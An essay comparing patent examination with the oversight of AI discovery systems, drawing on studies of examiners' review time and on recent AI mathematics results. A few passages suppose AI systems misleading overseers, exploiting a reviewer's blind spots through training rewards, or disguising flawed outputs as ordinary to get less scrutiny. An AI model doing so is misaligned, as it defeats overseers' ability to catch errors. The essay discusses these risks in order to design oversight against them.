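# Judging novel AI outputs: what patent examination shows about overseeing AI discovery systems

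## The overseer's problem and how patent offices handle it

An AI discovery system is an AI system whose developers present its outputs as new findings, such as proofs, materials, drugs, designs or research ideas. An overseer, which may be a person, a team or a second AI system, has to accept or reject each output before others rely on it. Because the finding is new, the overseer has no known answer to check it against. Patent examiners have done a comparable job for generations. They spend two or three working days on each application, deciding whether an unfamiliar invention is new and whether it goes beyond an obvious step from what people already knew. Economists and government auditors have studied examiners' mistakes in detail, and their studies provide evidence on a task that AI developers have only recently begun to face.

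### A proof with no answer key

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results by an internal version of its model Astra. One concerns groups, the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry. Roughly, a group is sofic if simpler finite structures approximate it faithfully. For more than two decades nobody knew whether every group is sofic, until Astra constructed one that is not. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computation at OpenAI's prices.

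Astra also wrote the proof in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every inference, and the proof passed. A Lean certificate covers the proposition as encoded, given the definitions and imported results. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore distinguishes the encoded proposition from the theorem in the manuscript, and both from the achievement that the developer advertises. A human still has to compare the three. Sienicki and Sienicki examined two assessments of the non-sofic group, and neither reports a substantive error.

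Whether the result was new is a harder question. Nobody had exhibited a non-sofic group before, so the theorem was new. But in its first announcement, OpenAI also said the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Fournier-Facio (2026), in *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, pointed out that this was wrong for this problem, because the key step builds on a 2016 paper by Gábor Kun and a 2019 paper by Kun and Andreas Thom. OpenAI removed the sentence two days after publishing it.

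Another question is how large the new step was. The Rényi Institute, a mathematics institute in Budapest, has separated the old parts of the proof from the new one. Kun had shown that a negligible change splits the finite graphs approximating a certain rigid kind of group into well-connected pieces. In 2019, Kun and Thom worked out what follows when the whole approximation sits on a single such piece. Astra connected the two results by finding a way to match the separate pieces and extract one to which the 2019 theorem applies. Fournier-Facio thinks that experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the connecting statement, but might never have thought of stating it. There are a great many ways to strengthen the 2019 theorem. Many are surely false, many others may be true but useless, and an AI system can try a lot of them. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs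 commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

The last question is whether the result matters. OpenAI called the problem central to group theory, but other mathematicians' responses are better evidence. Fournier-Facio posted a different source of non-sofic groups on the evening of the announcement, and Kun and Thom followed within a week with a more robust construction.

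An output can pass on one of these counts and fail on another. Several examples come from the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which a public website now collects. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that AI systems correctly proved Erdős problem 397 in January 2026, but the problem turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. Problem 728 was open, but Liu counts it as minor and within reach of known methods. A few months earlier, Kevin Weil of OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the post has since disappeared, because GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. This work was useful as literature search, and *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten such finds under that description.

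### Scalable oversight and its two errors

AI researchers call the overseer's problem scalable oversight, and their definitions differ in emphasis. Amodei and colleagues, who framed the problem in 2016, were concerned with making good use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the relevant skills. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones. All three definitions are compatible with the argument by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long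 before its difficulty does. To cover all of these concerns, scalable oversight could be defined as methods meant to let an overseer judge work that is too hard, too new or too plentiful to check unaided.

Experiments on overseeing AI usually have an answer key. Bowman and colleagues had people use an unreliable chatbot to help them answer hard exam questions and, under a time limit, questions about a long story. The human-chatbot pairs scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than the people did unaided. The experimenters could calculate these differences because they had the right answers. Nobody has them for a non-sofic group or a new compound, which is one reason to look at patent examination, where later events have supplied a partial substitute.

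An overseer can accept an output that fails the standard (a false grant) or reject one that meets it (a false rejection). A single accuracy figure can obscure which error the overseer is making. If 90 of every 100 outputs deserve rejection, an overseer who rejects everything is right 90 percent of the time but misses every real discovery. False grants are also easier to detect. A wrongly granted patent is a public document that competitors have a reason to attack, whereas a wrongly refused application may leave only an abandoned file. The evidence on false grants will therefore probably always be richer than the evidence on false rejections, in patents and in AI alike.

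### One application from filing to search

Suppose an angler applies to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) for a patent on a fishing lure. The lure has a hollow, fish-shaped body, a loose steel bead that rattles inside it, a sloping lip that makes it dive, and a light that switches on in water. The application contains a specification, which describes the lure and how to make it, and one or more claims. A claim is the exact statement of what the applicant says is new, and it sets the boundary of the legal right. The examiner judges the claim, so an application for a good lure can fail if the claim is badly written.

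GAO's *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes what happens next. The USPTO checks that the application is complete, and a contractor classifies it by subject. It then goes to one of nine technology centers and, within it, to an art unit, a small group of examiners who specialize in related technology. A supervisor there assigns it to an examiner. According to GAO, supervisors go by each examiner's workload and don't consider the examiner's skills or the application's complexity. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, who interviewed former supervisors for *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, describe the assignment as generally random, with occasional exceptions for reasons such as a backlog. On either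 account, whether the angler gets a strict or a lenient examiner is close to luck. When similar applications reach different examiners more or less by chance, researchers can use differences in the outcomes to learn about the examiners and their working conditions.

An examiner has a fixed number of hours for each application, which depends on the examiner's seniority and the technology. An examiner who gets 16.6 hours for a fishing lure, GAO's example of a simple technology, would get 27.7 hours for an application on satellite communication. A junior colleague might get 30.2 hours for the lure. The average over all applications is about 20 hours. Frakes and Wasserman find that examiners grant more often when they have less time.

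In fiscal year 2024 the USPTO received about 527,000 new applications and granted about 365,000 patents. Some of those patents came from applications filed in earlier years, so dividing grants by applications does not give a grant rate. The office employed 8,944 examiners at the end of the year, or one for roughly every 59 new applications. At the average time allowed per application, examining 59 applications would take close to 1,200 hours.

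Examiners spend a large part of those hours searching for prior art, meaning everything publicly known before the filing date, in patents, papers or anywhere else. GAO puts the share at about half in one place and about 40 percent in another. Applicants must disclose any relevant documents they know of, and the examiner looks for more. Before searching, the examiner reads the claim as broadly as its wording reasonably allows, since a broad claim overlaps with more of what already exists.

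### Novelty and non-obviousness

To be patented in the US, an invention must be useful and of a kind that the law allows. Abstract ideas and laws of nature are excluded, so a theorem about groups would not qualify. The application must describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled reader to make and use it. The invention must also be novel and non-obvious, and both conditions require a comparison with prior art. A claim chart sets out this comparison, with the features of the claim down the side and the earlier documents across the top. The chart below covers the lure under two assumptions about what the search finds. All the documents in it are fictional.

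| Feature in the claim | First version: an old tackle catalog | Second version: an earlier lure patent | Second version: a night-float patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow, fish-shaped body | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loose steel bead that rattles | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sloping lip that makes the lure dive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Light that switches on in water | Yes | No | Yes |

Under the first assumption, the claim lacks novelty. USPTO's *Anticipation*, a section of the examiners' manual, requires a single piece of prior art to contain every element of the claim, "either expressly or inherently described". The catalog therefore need not mention rattling if a loose steel bead in a hollow body would rattle anyway. Under the second assumption, the lure is novel because neither patent shows all four features.

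The examiner then has to decide whether the lure was obvious. The statutory test is whether the invention as a whole would have been obvious, before the filing date, to a hypothetical person of ordinary skill in the field. USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* tell examiners to answer three factual questions from a 1966 Supreme Court case, *Graham v. John Deere*: what the prior art contains, how the claim differs from it, and what the level of ordinary skill in the field is. For the lure, the prior art is the two patents, the difference from the earlier lure is the light, and the person of ordinary skill is a competent designer of fishing tackle.

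To decide whether the claim is obvious, the examiner also needs a reason why the designer would have bridged the gap. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court asked whether the inventor had done more than use known parts for their usual functions, with a result that anyone in the field could have foreseen. A light makes a float visible in dark water and would presumably do the same for a lure, so this claim looks obvious. The Court also warned against underestimating the designer, since a person of ordinary skill has ordinary creativity and can often fit several patents together like pieces of a puzzle.

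The applicant can answer with evidence of commercial success, a long-felt need, the failure of others or unexpected results, all of which the guidelines mention. If several manufacturers had tried to put lights into rattling lures and the bead had broken the light every time, an angler who solved that problem would have a much better case on the same chart.

The non-sofic group is a useful example to enter in such a chart, although nobody could patent it. It passes on novelty because no earlier document contains the whole result. Most of its parts are old. The link between the two families of algebraic objects in Astra's construction dates from 2004, the splitting into pieces from 2016, and the theorem about a single piece from 2019. The bridging statement, however, appears in no earlier document. Fournier-Facio tested how much depended on it by keeping the statement and replacing the surrounding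 construction with standard tools. He still obtained a non-sofic group, which suggested to him that the bridging statement was the real novelty. Whether it was obvious depends on what abilities the person of ordinary skill is assumed to have. A specialist who was given the statement could probably have proved it, but might not have thought of it independently. Scientific American attributed Astra's success to "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces", the same image the Supreme Court used. If such patience becomes ordinary, more results will look obvious by this standard.

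### From the first decision to a patent

The examiner reports the result in an office action, a written decision that accepts or rejects each claim and gives reasons for any rejection. For the lure in the second version, the office action would list what each patent shows and explain why a tackle designer would have combined them. The reasons are essential because an examiner who cannot state a proper ground for rejection has to grant the patent.

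Most applications do not get through this first round unchanged. The applicant can dispute the reasoning or amend the claim. Our angler might add a fifth feature, in which the bead closes an electrical contact so that the light flashes with each rattle. Neither patent shows this feature, so the examiner has to search and compare again, now with much less time. The examiner then issues a final decision, though a rejected applicant can still pay for further examination or appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the USPTO. If the examiner allows the claim and the applicant pays the fees, the patent can last up to 20 years from filing.

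Even after a patent is granted, a competitor can ask the board or a federal court to cancel it, although GAO reports that challengers bring fewer than 1 percent of patents before the board.

### Where the comparison with AI oversight holds

Examiners regularly face content they never learned. In focus groups GAO held with nearly 50 of them, one pointed out that CRISPR gene editing and mRNA technology were not prevalent when that examiner earned a degree. Others described applications that combine more technologies than any one examiner would know. Specialists reading AI output are in much the same position. Fournier-Facio works on the questions that Astra's proof addresses, but he did not know about the link from 2004 until he read about it in the proof.

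The submitter also wants approval. In a 2023 survey, examiners told the USPTO that some applicants file claims so broad that they obscure the invention, then rewrite them heavily after the first office action, when the examiner has little time left. USPTO officials gave GAO a kinder explanation: applicants often don't know at filing whether an invention will sell, so they put off the expense of careful drafting until they do. Each explanation may be true of some applicants. AI developers also benefit when their results sound impressive. Fournier-Facio told a reporter that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work in the paper, and blamed the publicity around it for the overstatement. An AI system might also try to mislead its overseer, and Bowman and colleagues say oversight methods must work even then.

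The search for earlier work also has no natural end. The USPTO alone has issued more than 12 million patents, up from just under 9 million at the start of 2015, and foreign patents and the scientific literature count as well. A search that finds no earlier work therefore can't prove that none exists. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a volunteer with a strong record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found none, but it acknowledges that one can't be ruled out. This caution is reasonable. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a study of AI work on the Erdős problems that classified 13 as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and eight were already in the literature.

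### Where it is weak

Patent examination is much more about newness than about truth. According to Frakes and Wasserman, examiners spend their time reading the application, searching, comparing, writing rejections, answering arguments and often interviewing the applicant's attorney. They do not test the invention. An overseer of AI usually first has to establish whether a result is correct. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, about half of them unverified. Liu reports that within days three had been withdrawn over a sign error and fourteen had been revised. Patent evidence is little help with errors of that kind. It applies most directly where a machine has already checked the proof, as with the non-sofic group, and the remaining questions are what the result adds and which earlier work it adds to.

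A patent office can also tolerate some mistakes because a tribunal can cancel a patent later, though businesses may have paid for licenses or lawyers in the meantime. Withdrawing a manuscript is easy enough. But AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, and Bodkin and colleagues note that a flaw that reaches a trained model through such research may never be detected, and is expensive to remove because the developer has to retrain the model. When an accepted output feeds into something hard to undo, the first decision has to catch more of the mistakes.

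Speed is another problem. The 722 manuscripts came from one company's attempts at about 4,000 problems. Reviewing them at the patent office's average of 20 hours each would take over 14,000 hours, a year's examination work for about twelve examiners, and 20 hours is not long for reviewing a research paper in mathematics. Human inventors collectively file many applications, but none can answer a rejection with a thousand variations by the next morning, as an AI system might.

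Of the differences between patent examination and overseeing AI, training probably deserves the most attention.

Bowman and colleagues describe supervision as taking the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, so the overseer's verdicts can shape the system that produces the next output. Patent attorneys also learn from rejections, but slowly and case by case. A developer who trains a model on an overseer's decisions pushes it toward whatever that overseer accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. For example, if the overseer tends to miss prior art in foreign languages, training will reward outputs that repeat such work. Error rates measured on patent applicants therefore probably understate how often a reviewer will err when its verdicts are also the training reward.

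## Deciding how much review time each output gets

An overseer who doesn't have time to review every output thoroughly has to decide how long to spend on each one. The USPTO allots examiners' time by a fixed schedule, regardless of how important an invention is. Examiners get less time per application after each promotion, so economists can compare decisions the same examiner made with more and less time. Their results are probably the best evidence on the effect of an extra hour of review.

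### The same examiners with fewer hours

Most patent examiners start around grade GS-7 on the federal pay scale and move up toward GS-14. Each promotion cuts their time per application by 10 to 15 percent, presumably because the patent office expects experienced examiners to work faster. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner had 45.1 hours per application at GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. In compound tools, one of the simplest, an examiner had 19.7 hours at GS-7 and 10.2 at GS-14.

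To test whether experience makes up for the lost time, Frakes and Wasserman collected applications filed from March 2001 onward that had a final outcome by July 2012. Their main analysis, published in 2017, covers about 1.16 million applications and nearly 9,000 examiners. They got the examiners' grades and years of service from staff rosters requested under freedom of information law.

Frakes and Wasserman gave each examiner a personal baseline, because the people who stay and win promotion may have been more lenient all along. That would distort a simple comparison of junior and senior examiners. In their model, the chance of a grant is the sum of that baseline and effects for the year, the examiner's grade and, in some versions, years of experience. The grade effect then reflects changes within one person's career. It could still be misleading if promoted examiners started receiving better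 applications, but two features that examiners can't influence, the size of the applicant and whether it had already filed abroad, hardly changed with promotion.

The table shows the results. The hours are for artificial intelligence, and the grant rates are for all technologies together.

| Grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | The same rise, allowing for experience |
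|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign first decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14, may sign all decisions alone | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The average grant rate was 68 percent, so a rise of 18.6 points is large. Part of the rise reflects experience, because examiners gain years and grades together. Grant rates go up by about 7 points after an examiner's first two years, stay there for a while, and return to the starting level by year 14. After accounting for experience, the move from GS-7 to GS-14 still adds 10.3 points.

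An examiner's grant rate jumps at promotion, then eventually drifts down while the examiner stays in the new grade. After nine or more years at GS-14, examiners' grant rates are over 5 percentage points lower than when they entered the grade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to put together good rejections in the time they have, until the next promotion cuts that time again.

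Promoted examiners also did less of the time-consuming work. Obviousness rejections take especially long because the examiner usually has to combine several documents. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of rejections based on obviousness fell by 5 percentage points, compared with an average of 45 percent. As a rough measure of searching, Frakes and Wasserman used the share of documents cited in each patent that came from the examiner instead of the applicant. That share fell by 5.1 points, or 2 points after allowing for experience. The search measure is weaker than the obviousness measure because it covers only granted applications, and promotion changes which applications are granted.

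### Whether the extra grants were mistakes

Senior examiners may have a higher grant rate because they make more mistakes, or because junior examiners reject too many applications. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application. Of these patents, 44 percent also succeeded at both foreign offices. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both than patents granted by GS-7 examiners.

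Suppose an examiner grants 50 of every 100 applications before a promotion, and 25 of those inventions also win patents abroad. After the promotion, the examiner grants 60 of every 100, and 27 win patents abroad. The success rate abroad falls from 50 to 45 percent because only 2 of the 10 extra patents succeed there. Frakes and Wasserman can't identify the extra patents individually, but a falling success rate means that they were weaker on average than the rest.

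The European and Japanese offices make mistakes too, and inventions with patent applications on three continents are unlikely to be typical. The comparison therefore shows that the additional patents were more doubtful than average, but not how many were invalid.

Senior examiners may instead grant more patents because they have less supervision. Until examiners reach the upper half of GS-13, a colleague with signing authority must approve their work. After that they can sign first decisions alone, and at GS-14 they can sign all decisions alone.

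The timing suggests that looser supervision is not the full explanation. After allowing for experience, 6.6 of the 10.3 points appear before an examiner can sign anything alone. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors might informally relax at earlier promotions. But grant rates later fall within each grade, so supervisors would have to relax suddenly at each promotion and then slowly tighten again, which seems unlikely. Frakes and Wasserman also note that obviousness rejections fell more than any other kind, as one would expect if time were short. This argument is less convincing, because an examiner who was avoiding effort might also skip the most laborious work first.

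### Where an extra hour helps

Their later work on drugs tests the role of time more directly. A drug company usually patents the active ingredient first. It may then apply for secondary patents on other features, such as a slow-release capsule. These expire later, so they can keep cheaper generics off the market longer.

Patent applications for active ingredients and for slow-release capsules require different work from an examiner. A chemical structure defines an active ingredient precisely, the patent office has good tools for searching structures, and the rules for judging similar compounds are fairly clear. For a slow-release capsule, the examiner has to search more widely for reasons someone would have wanted one, then decide whether making it was obvious. If review time affects examiners' decisions, it should affect them more for the capsule.

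Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, compared patents that examiners granted in the year before a promotion with those granted in the year after. For secondary patents, the share that also succeeded at the European office dropped by 9.7 percentage points. This share was roughly flat before the promotion, fell when it came, and recovered over several quarters. For active-ingredient patents, the drop was 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. That sample had only 162 patents, so a modest effect remains possible, but the difference between the two kinds of patent is statistically clear.

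They also looked at February 2010, when the USPTO gave every examiner two more hours per application. After the change, secondary patents did better at the European office, while active-ingredient patents did about as well as before. Examiners' signing authority didn't change, so lighter supervision can't explain this result. Some other change at the office in 2010 might explain it, but only if it improved decisions on secondary patents, such as those on capsules, without affecting decisions on active ingredients.

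These findings suggest that overseers of AI discovery systems should ask which judgments an extra hour of review would improve. When a machine has already checked a proof, a reviewer would probably waste that hour rereading the steps. It might be better spent comparing the theorem with earlier papers or deciding whether the formal statement the machine checked matches the one in the manuscript.

### The dispute over whether more review pays

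Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, argued that extra examination time costs more than it saves, even if it prevents bad patents. Few patents ever lead to a lawsuit or a license, and most "simply sit on a shelf unused", so society would do better to let courts look closely at the few that matter than to pay for a longer examination of them all. The office is "rationally ignorant" about the rest because finding out whether they are valid costs more than the answer is worth.

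To test this, Lemley had to guess what would happen if examiners had twice as much time. He assumed that the office would issue 10 percent fewer patents, litigation costs would fall by 10 percent, and applicants would pay their attorneys twice as much. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, credits him with identifying the main tradeoffs but calls some of his figures rough guesses.

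In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019), Frakes and Wasserman replaced the guesses with estimates from about 3.9 million applications. They again used examiners' promotions, this time tracking which applications later featured in lawsuits. An application decided by a GS-14 examiner was about 1.8 times as likely to do so as one decided by a GS-7 examiner. They estimated that doubling every examiner's review time would reduce the number of patents by 27 percent and patent litigation by 44 percent.

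The additional examination hours would cost an estimated $660 million a year and save an estimated $904 million. Of the savings, $491 million would come from avoided lawsuits, $112 million from avoided cases before the patent office's appeal board, and $301 million from lower attorneys' fees during examination. Those fees would fall because examiners with more time seem to need fewer rounds of argument with the applicant.

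Without that last item, the savings come to $603 million, slightly less than the cost. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* reports that Frakes and Wasserman heavily discounted their first estimate of the item's savings because of concerns about the method. Lawsuits also happen years after examination, so the savings depend on the discount rate. At 7 percent a year instead of 3, the savings from lawsuits and board cases drop to about $502 million.

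On the other hand, the litigation estimate could be much too low. Before discounting, it ranges from $432 million to $2.3 billion, depending on how much money is at stake in lawsuits that end without an award. The calculation also leaves out several harms from invalid patents, including high prices, license fees for things that should be free to use, and research that competitors abandon, because they are hard to price. Lemley's conclusion no longer follows from his numbers, but the case for doubling everyone's time rests largely on these unpriced harms.

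A more selective increase in review time looks better. In the drug study, Frakes and Wasserman estimated that 50 percent more time for secondary drug applications would cost $20 million a year and save about $32 million in litigation. The estimated saving ranges from $4 million to $47 million, so it might not cover the cost. Still, at the central estimate and a 7 percent discount rate, each dollar saves about $1.60 in litigation, compared with about 76 cents in lawsuits and board cases when every examiner's time doubles. Part of the difference is probably that the first extra hours help more than later ones.

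Litigation is also a small part of the effect on drugs. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that one year of more careful review would eventually bring generic competition forward by a total of 16.9 years across all the drugs affected. They value the gain to consumers at $3.9 billion in present terms. Drug companies would earn less and might develop fewer new drugs, though economists disagree about how strong this effect is. The consumer gain is a reason to take the question seriously, but it is not the net benefit.

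Critics have objected to the costing's premises as well as its arithmetic. Gene Quinn, a patent attorney who founded IPWatchdog, argues that it is irrational to expect perfection from an examination that costs $10,000 to $20,000 when challengers may spend over $1 million attacking the patent. He says the estimates wrongly assume that examiners will find the best prior art if they have more time. But the estimates depend only on more time leading to fewer weak patents, which the promotion data support.

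Two of Quinn's other objections are stronger. The appeal board might accept just as many cases to keep its judges busy even if there were fewer weak patents, in which case the $112 million would not be saved. The office also has trouble hiring and keeping good examiners. Doubling the time per application without creating a backlog would take roughly twice as many examiner hours, and a cost estimate based on current salaries doesn't account for the difficulty of finding the extra staff.

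One weakness of Lemley's alternative is that it relies on someone bringing the important cases to court. IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004) quotes Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges, who found "a grave imbalance of incentives" between patent owners and potential challengers. A company that pays to overturn a patent frees its competitors from it too, so it may prefer to buy a license and let the patent stand. AI outputs could have the same problem. Everyone who relies on a flawed result would benefit from a correction, but each may wait for someone else to check the result.

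### What happened when examiners got more time

In 2019 the USPTO raised the average review time per application by about 9 percent. According to GAO, the office says that the number of decisions failing at least one legal requirement has since fallen by 27 percent, from 2,708 in fiscal year 2020 to 1,984 in fiscal year 2023. These figures probably come from the office's quality audits, which cover about 12,000 decisions a year. If so, the error rate fell from roughly 23 percent to 17 percent.

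The extra time may have helped, but we can't tell from these numbers. The first count dates from after the increase, so there is no baseline. During the same period, the office added AI search tools and changed examiners' performance reviews to give quality as much weight as output. Every examiner was on the new schedule, which gave them more time on average, so there is no obvious comparison group. A 27 percent fall in errors would also be surprisingly large for 9 percent more time. GAO concluded that the USPTO had not rigorously evaluated the effect, partly because it had never set a specific quality goal for the change.

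The office could have learned much more by introducing the increase in stages. If it had given a random half of the art units the additional time a year before the rest, it could have compared the two halves during that year. An AI developer that changes its review times could run such a comparison with little extra effort.

USPTO officials told GAO that giving examiners more time brings diminishing returns, and that applicants are satisfied with current speed and quality. Returns surely diminish eventually, but the 2017 study suggests that the office hadn't reached that point for the average application. The drug study suggests that it may have for active ingredients. Applicants' satisfaction is poor evidence about false grants, since an applicant who wrongly receives a patent has little reason to complain. Examiners in most of GAO's focus groups, by contrast, said that they often can't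 finish a thorough search in the time they have.

### Sharing out a fixed number of hours

AI makes the shortage of time worse because outputs can multiply much faster than reviewers. If the number of outputs doubles and the staff stays the same, the time for each output halves, which is about the same cut that an examiner sees in rising from GS-7 to GS-14. If AI overseers reacted like examiners, they would accept noticeably more outputs, and the additional ones would be weaker than average. How far they would react this way depends on their rules. Patent examiners lean toward acceptance when time runs out partly because they must grant whatever they can't justify rejecting.

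Mathematics had a sudden increase of this kind in October 2026, when OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. In the same month, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, responded to growing submissions by limiting how many papers each author could submit. A limit per author is easy to enforce and doesn't require anyone to judge which papers are important. It also encourages authors to submit their best work. But it can delay an author with several major results while letting through minor papers from everyone else.

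An overseer who can tell which outputs matter more can also give them more of the available time. Suppose a team has 2,000 hours to review 100 outputs. Ten are high-stakes, perhaps because the developer plans to use them in training its next model, and 90 are ordinary. One output in five is flawed in each group. With no review the team would accept every flawed output, and each ten hours spent reviewing an output halves the chance of missing a flaw in it. Accepting a flawed output does 1 unit of harm if it is ordinary and 32 if it is high-stakes. These numbers are invented, and 32 was chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

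For each output, the expected harm is the size of the stakes, times the one-in-five chance of a flaw, times the chance of missing it, which is 2^(−hours/10). The team should keep moving hours from ordinary to high-stakes outputs until one more hour would prevent the same expected harm in either group. If H is the time for a high-stakes output and L the time for an ordinary one, this happens when

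32 × 2^(−H/10) = 2^(−L/10).

Since 32 is 2 to the fifth power, H must be 50 hours more than L. The hours must also total 2,000, so 10H + 90L = 2,000. This gives H = 65 hours for each high-stakes output and L = 15 hours for each ordinary one.

| | Equal time | Concentrated time |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per high-stakes output | 20 | 65 |
| Hours per ordinary output | 20 | 15 |
| Flawed high-stakes outputs accepted | 0.50 | 0.02 |
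| Flawed ordinary outputs accepted | 4.50 | 6.36 |
| Total expected harm | 20.5 | 7.1 |

Concentrating the hours cuts the expected harm by about two-thirds, although the team accepts more flawed outputs overall. A manager who judged the team by its error rate would therefore prefer the plan with the higher expected harm.

The benefit depends on recognizing the high-stakes outputs in advance. Suppose the team gives 65 hours to ten outputs but chooses some of the wrong ones. It must find at least four of the ten that matter to do better than with equal time. If it chooses at random, it will find one on average, and the expected harm rises to about 26.

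The drug study estimates that the USPTO receives about 23,400 secondary drug applications a year, and that only around 400 of them lead to patents that companies later list for an approved drug. Because the office can't tell at filing which ones these will be, Frakes and Wasserman estimated the cost of giving extra time to the whole group. Even so, knowing that an application belonged to an important group was enough to make the extra hours look worthwhile.

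The submitter may know more about the stakes than the overseer does. Meurer (2019), commenting on the work of Frakes and Wasserman, listed "gold plated patents" among possible reforms. In such a scheme, applicants can pay for a more demanding examination and receive a patent that is harder to challenge, which would reveal which inventions they consider valuable. An AI developer could similarly require teams to request a full review before they use an output for anything important. But a team in a hurry might describe its output as unimportant, so the developer would need to tie the level of review to the permitted uses of the output, regardless of how the team describes it.

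That arrangement would keep the useful part of Lemley's argument. Lemley wanted to postpone careful scrutiny until it became clear which patents mattered, but by then a patent may already have done harm. A developer has more control over its own outputs, so it can give each one a short review on arrival and prohibit high-stakes uses until a longer review is complete. Most outputs would never need the longer review. The arrangement works less well once an output is public, because the developer can no longer control who relies on it.

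Review time should also depend on how much more review is likely to reveal, not only on the stakes. The example assumes that ten hours of review are equally effective for every output. If another ten hours would reveal almost nothing about a particular high-stakes output, the team should spend them elsewhere or find a different kind of test. The drug results suggest this can happen, since extra time had little visible effect on active ingredients.

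The time an output will need is often hard to predict. The USPTO asked a group of experienced examiners how long they spent reviewing the lists of earlier documents that applicants submit. When a list had over 100 documents, the review took less than an hour for about 29 percent of applications and three to four hours for about 41 percent. An overseer could hold some hours in reserve and assign them after a first look, but the reserve is useful only if reviewers can draw on it without damaging their standing. Patent examiners can ask their supervisors for more time, but according to GAO they find it hard to get. One called asking for it "a cardinal sin", and another said that the usual extension was one or two hours.

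Finally, an AI system might learn which outputs receive little attention. If it is trying to get a flawed result accepted, or if training has rewarded it for acceptance, it has an incentive to make that result look ordinary. The team in the example could respond by choosing two of the 90 ordinary outputs at random and reviewing each for 65 hours. This would take 100 additional hours, which the team could free up by shortening each of the other 88 reviews by a little over an hour. The system then couldn't predict which ordinary outputs would get a short review.

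## Setting the default decision, the reviewers' rewards and the limit on resubmissions

Patent examiners who run short of time grant more patents, rather than making more mistakes in both directions. This is mainly because the burden of proof is on the examiner, who must grant a patent unless they can show why the application should be rejected.

The law presumes that a newly filed application meets the requirements, so examiners must grant whatever they can't justify rejecting, as Frakes and Wasserman explain in *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017). Rejecting the fishing lure as obvious takes a search and a written argument, while granting the patent takes no comparable argument. An examiner who runs out of time halfway through the search has nothing to put in a rejection.

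Suppose that 50 of 100 applications deserve a patent, and that an examiner must grant an application unless they document a problem with it. With enough time, the examiner documents problems in 40 of the bad applications and wrongly grants 10. With half the time, the examiner documents problems in only 30 and wrongly grants 20. The good applications are still granted, as long as the examiner doesn't make up objections. If the examiner must instead document that an application meets the standard before granting it, the lack of time causes wrong refusals. For example, if it cuts the number of good applications the examiner can document from 40 to 30, wrong refusals rise from 10 to 20.

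### What examiners get credit for

The USPTO measures examiners' output in units called counts. According to GAO, a first office action earns 1.25 counts and each later step earns at most 0.5, however much new material the applicant has sent in. The office sensibly wants thorough first decisions, but this weighting leaves little time for the heavily rewritten claims that some applicants send in afterward. One examiner, who gets four hours for a final rejection, told GAO that this isn't enough to re-examine a whole set of claims. In the office's survey, examiners said that applicants rewrite claims this way to "force an allowance".

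Examiners can earn bonuses for meeting or exceeding their output and timeliness targets, but there is no similar bonus for quality. In 2014 a former official told Congress about a saying at the office that an examiner "never got fired for doing bad quality work", as long as the examiner did a lot of work. Ten years later, examiners in most of GAO's focus groups felt the same way. Frakes and Wasserman suggest this is hard to change because institutions tend to favor whatever they can easily measure. Every application counts toward an examiner's output, but the office can recheck only a few per examiner each year.

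Counts reward examiners for speed, and an examiner could meet the target with either decision if a rejection took no more work than a grant. The bias toward granting comes from combining an output target with a default that makes granting less work. If an AI developer reversed the default but still credited reviewers per decision, reviewers would have a reason to reject anything that takes a long time to understand. The developer would do better to require written reasons for both decisions, give both the same credit, and give more credit for reviewing a resubmission the more the submitter has changed.

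### When the office gains from a grant

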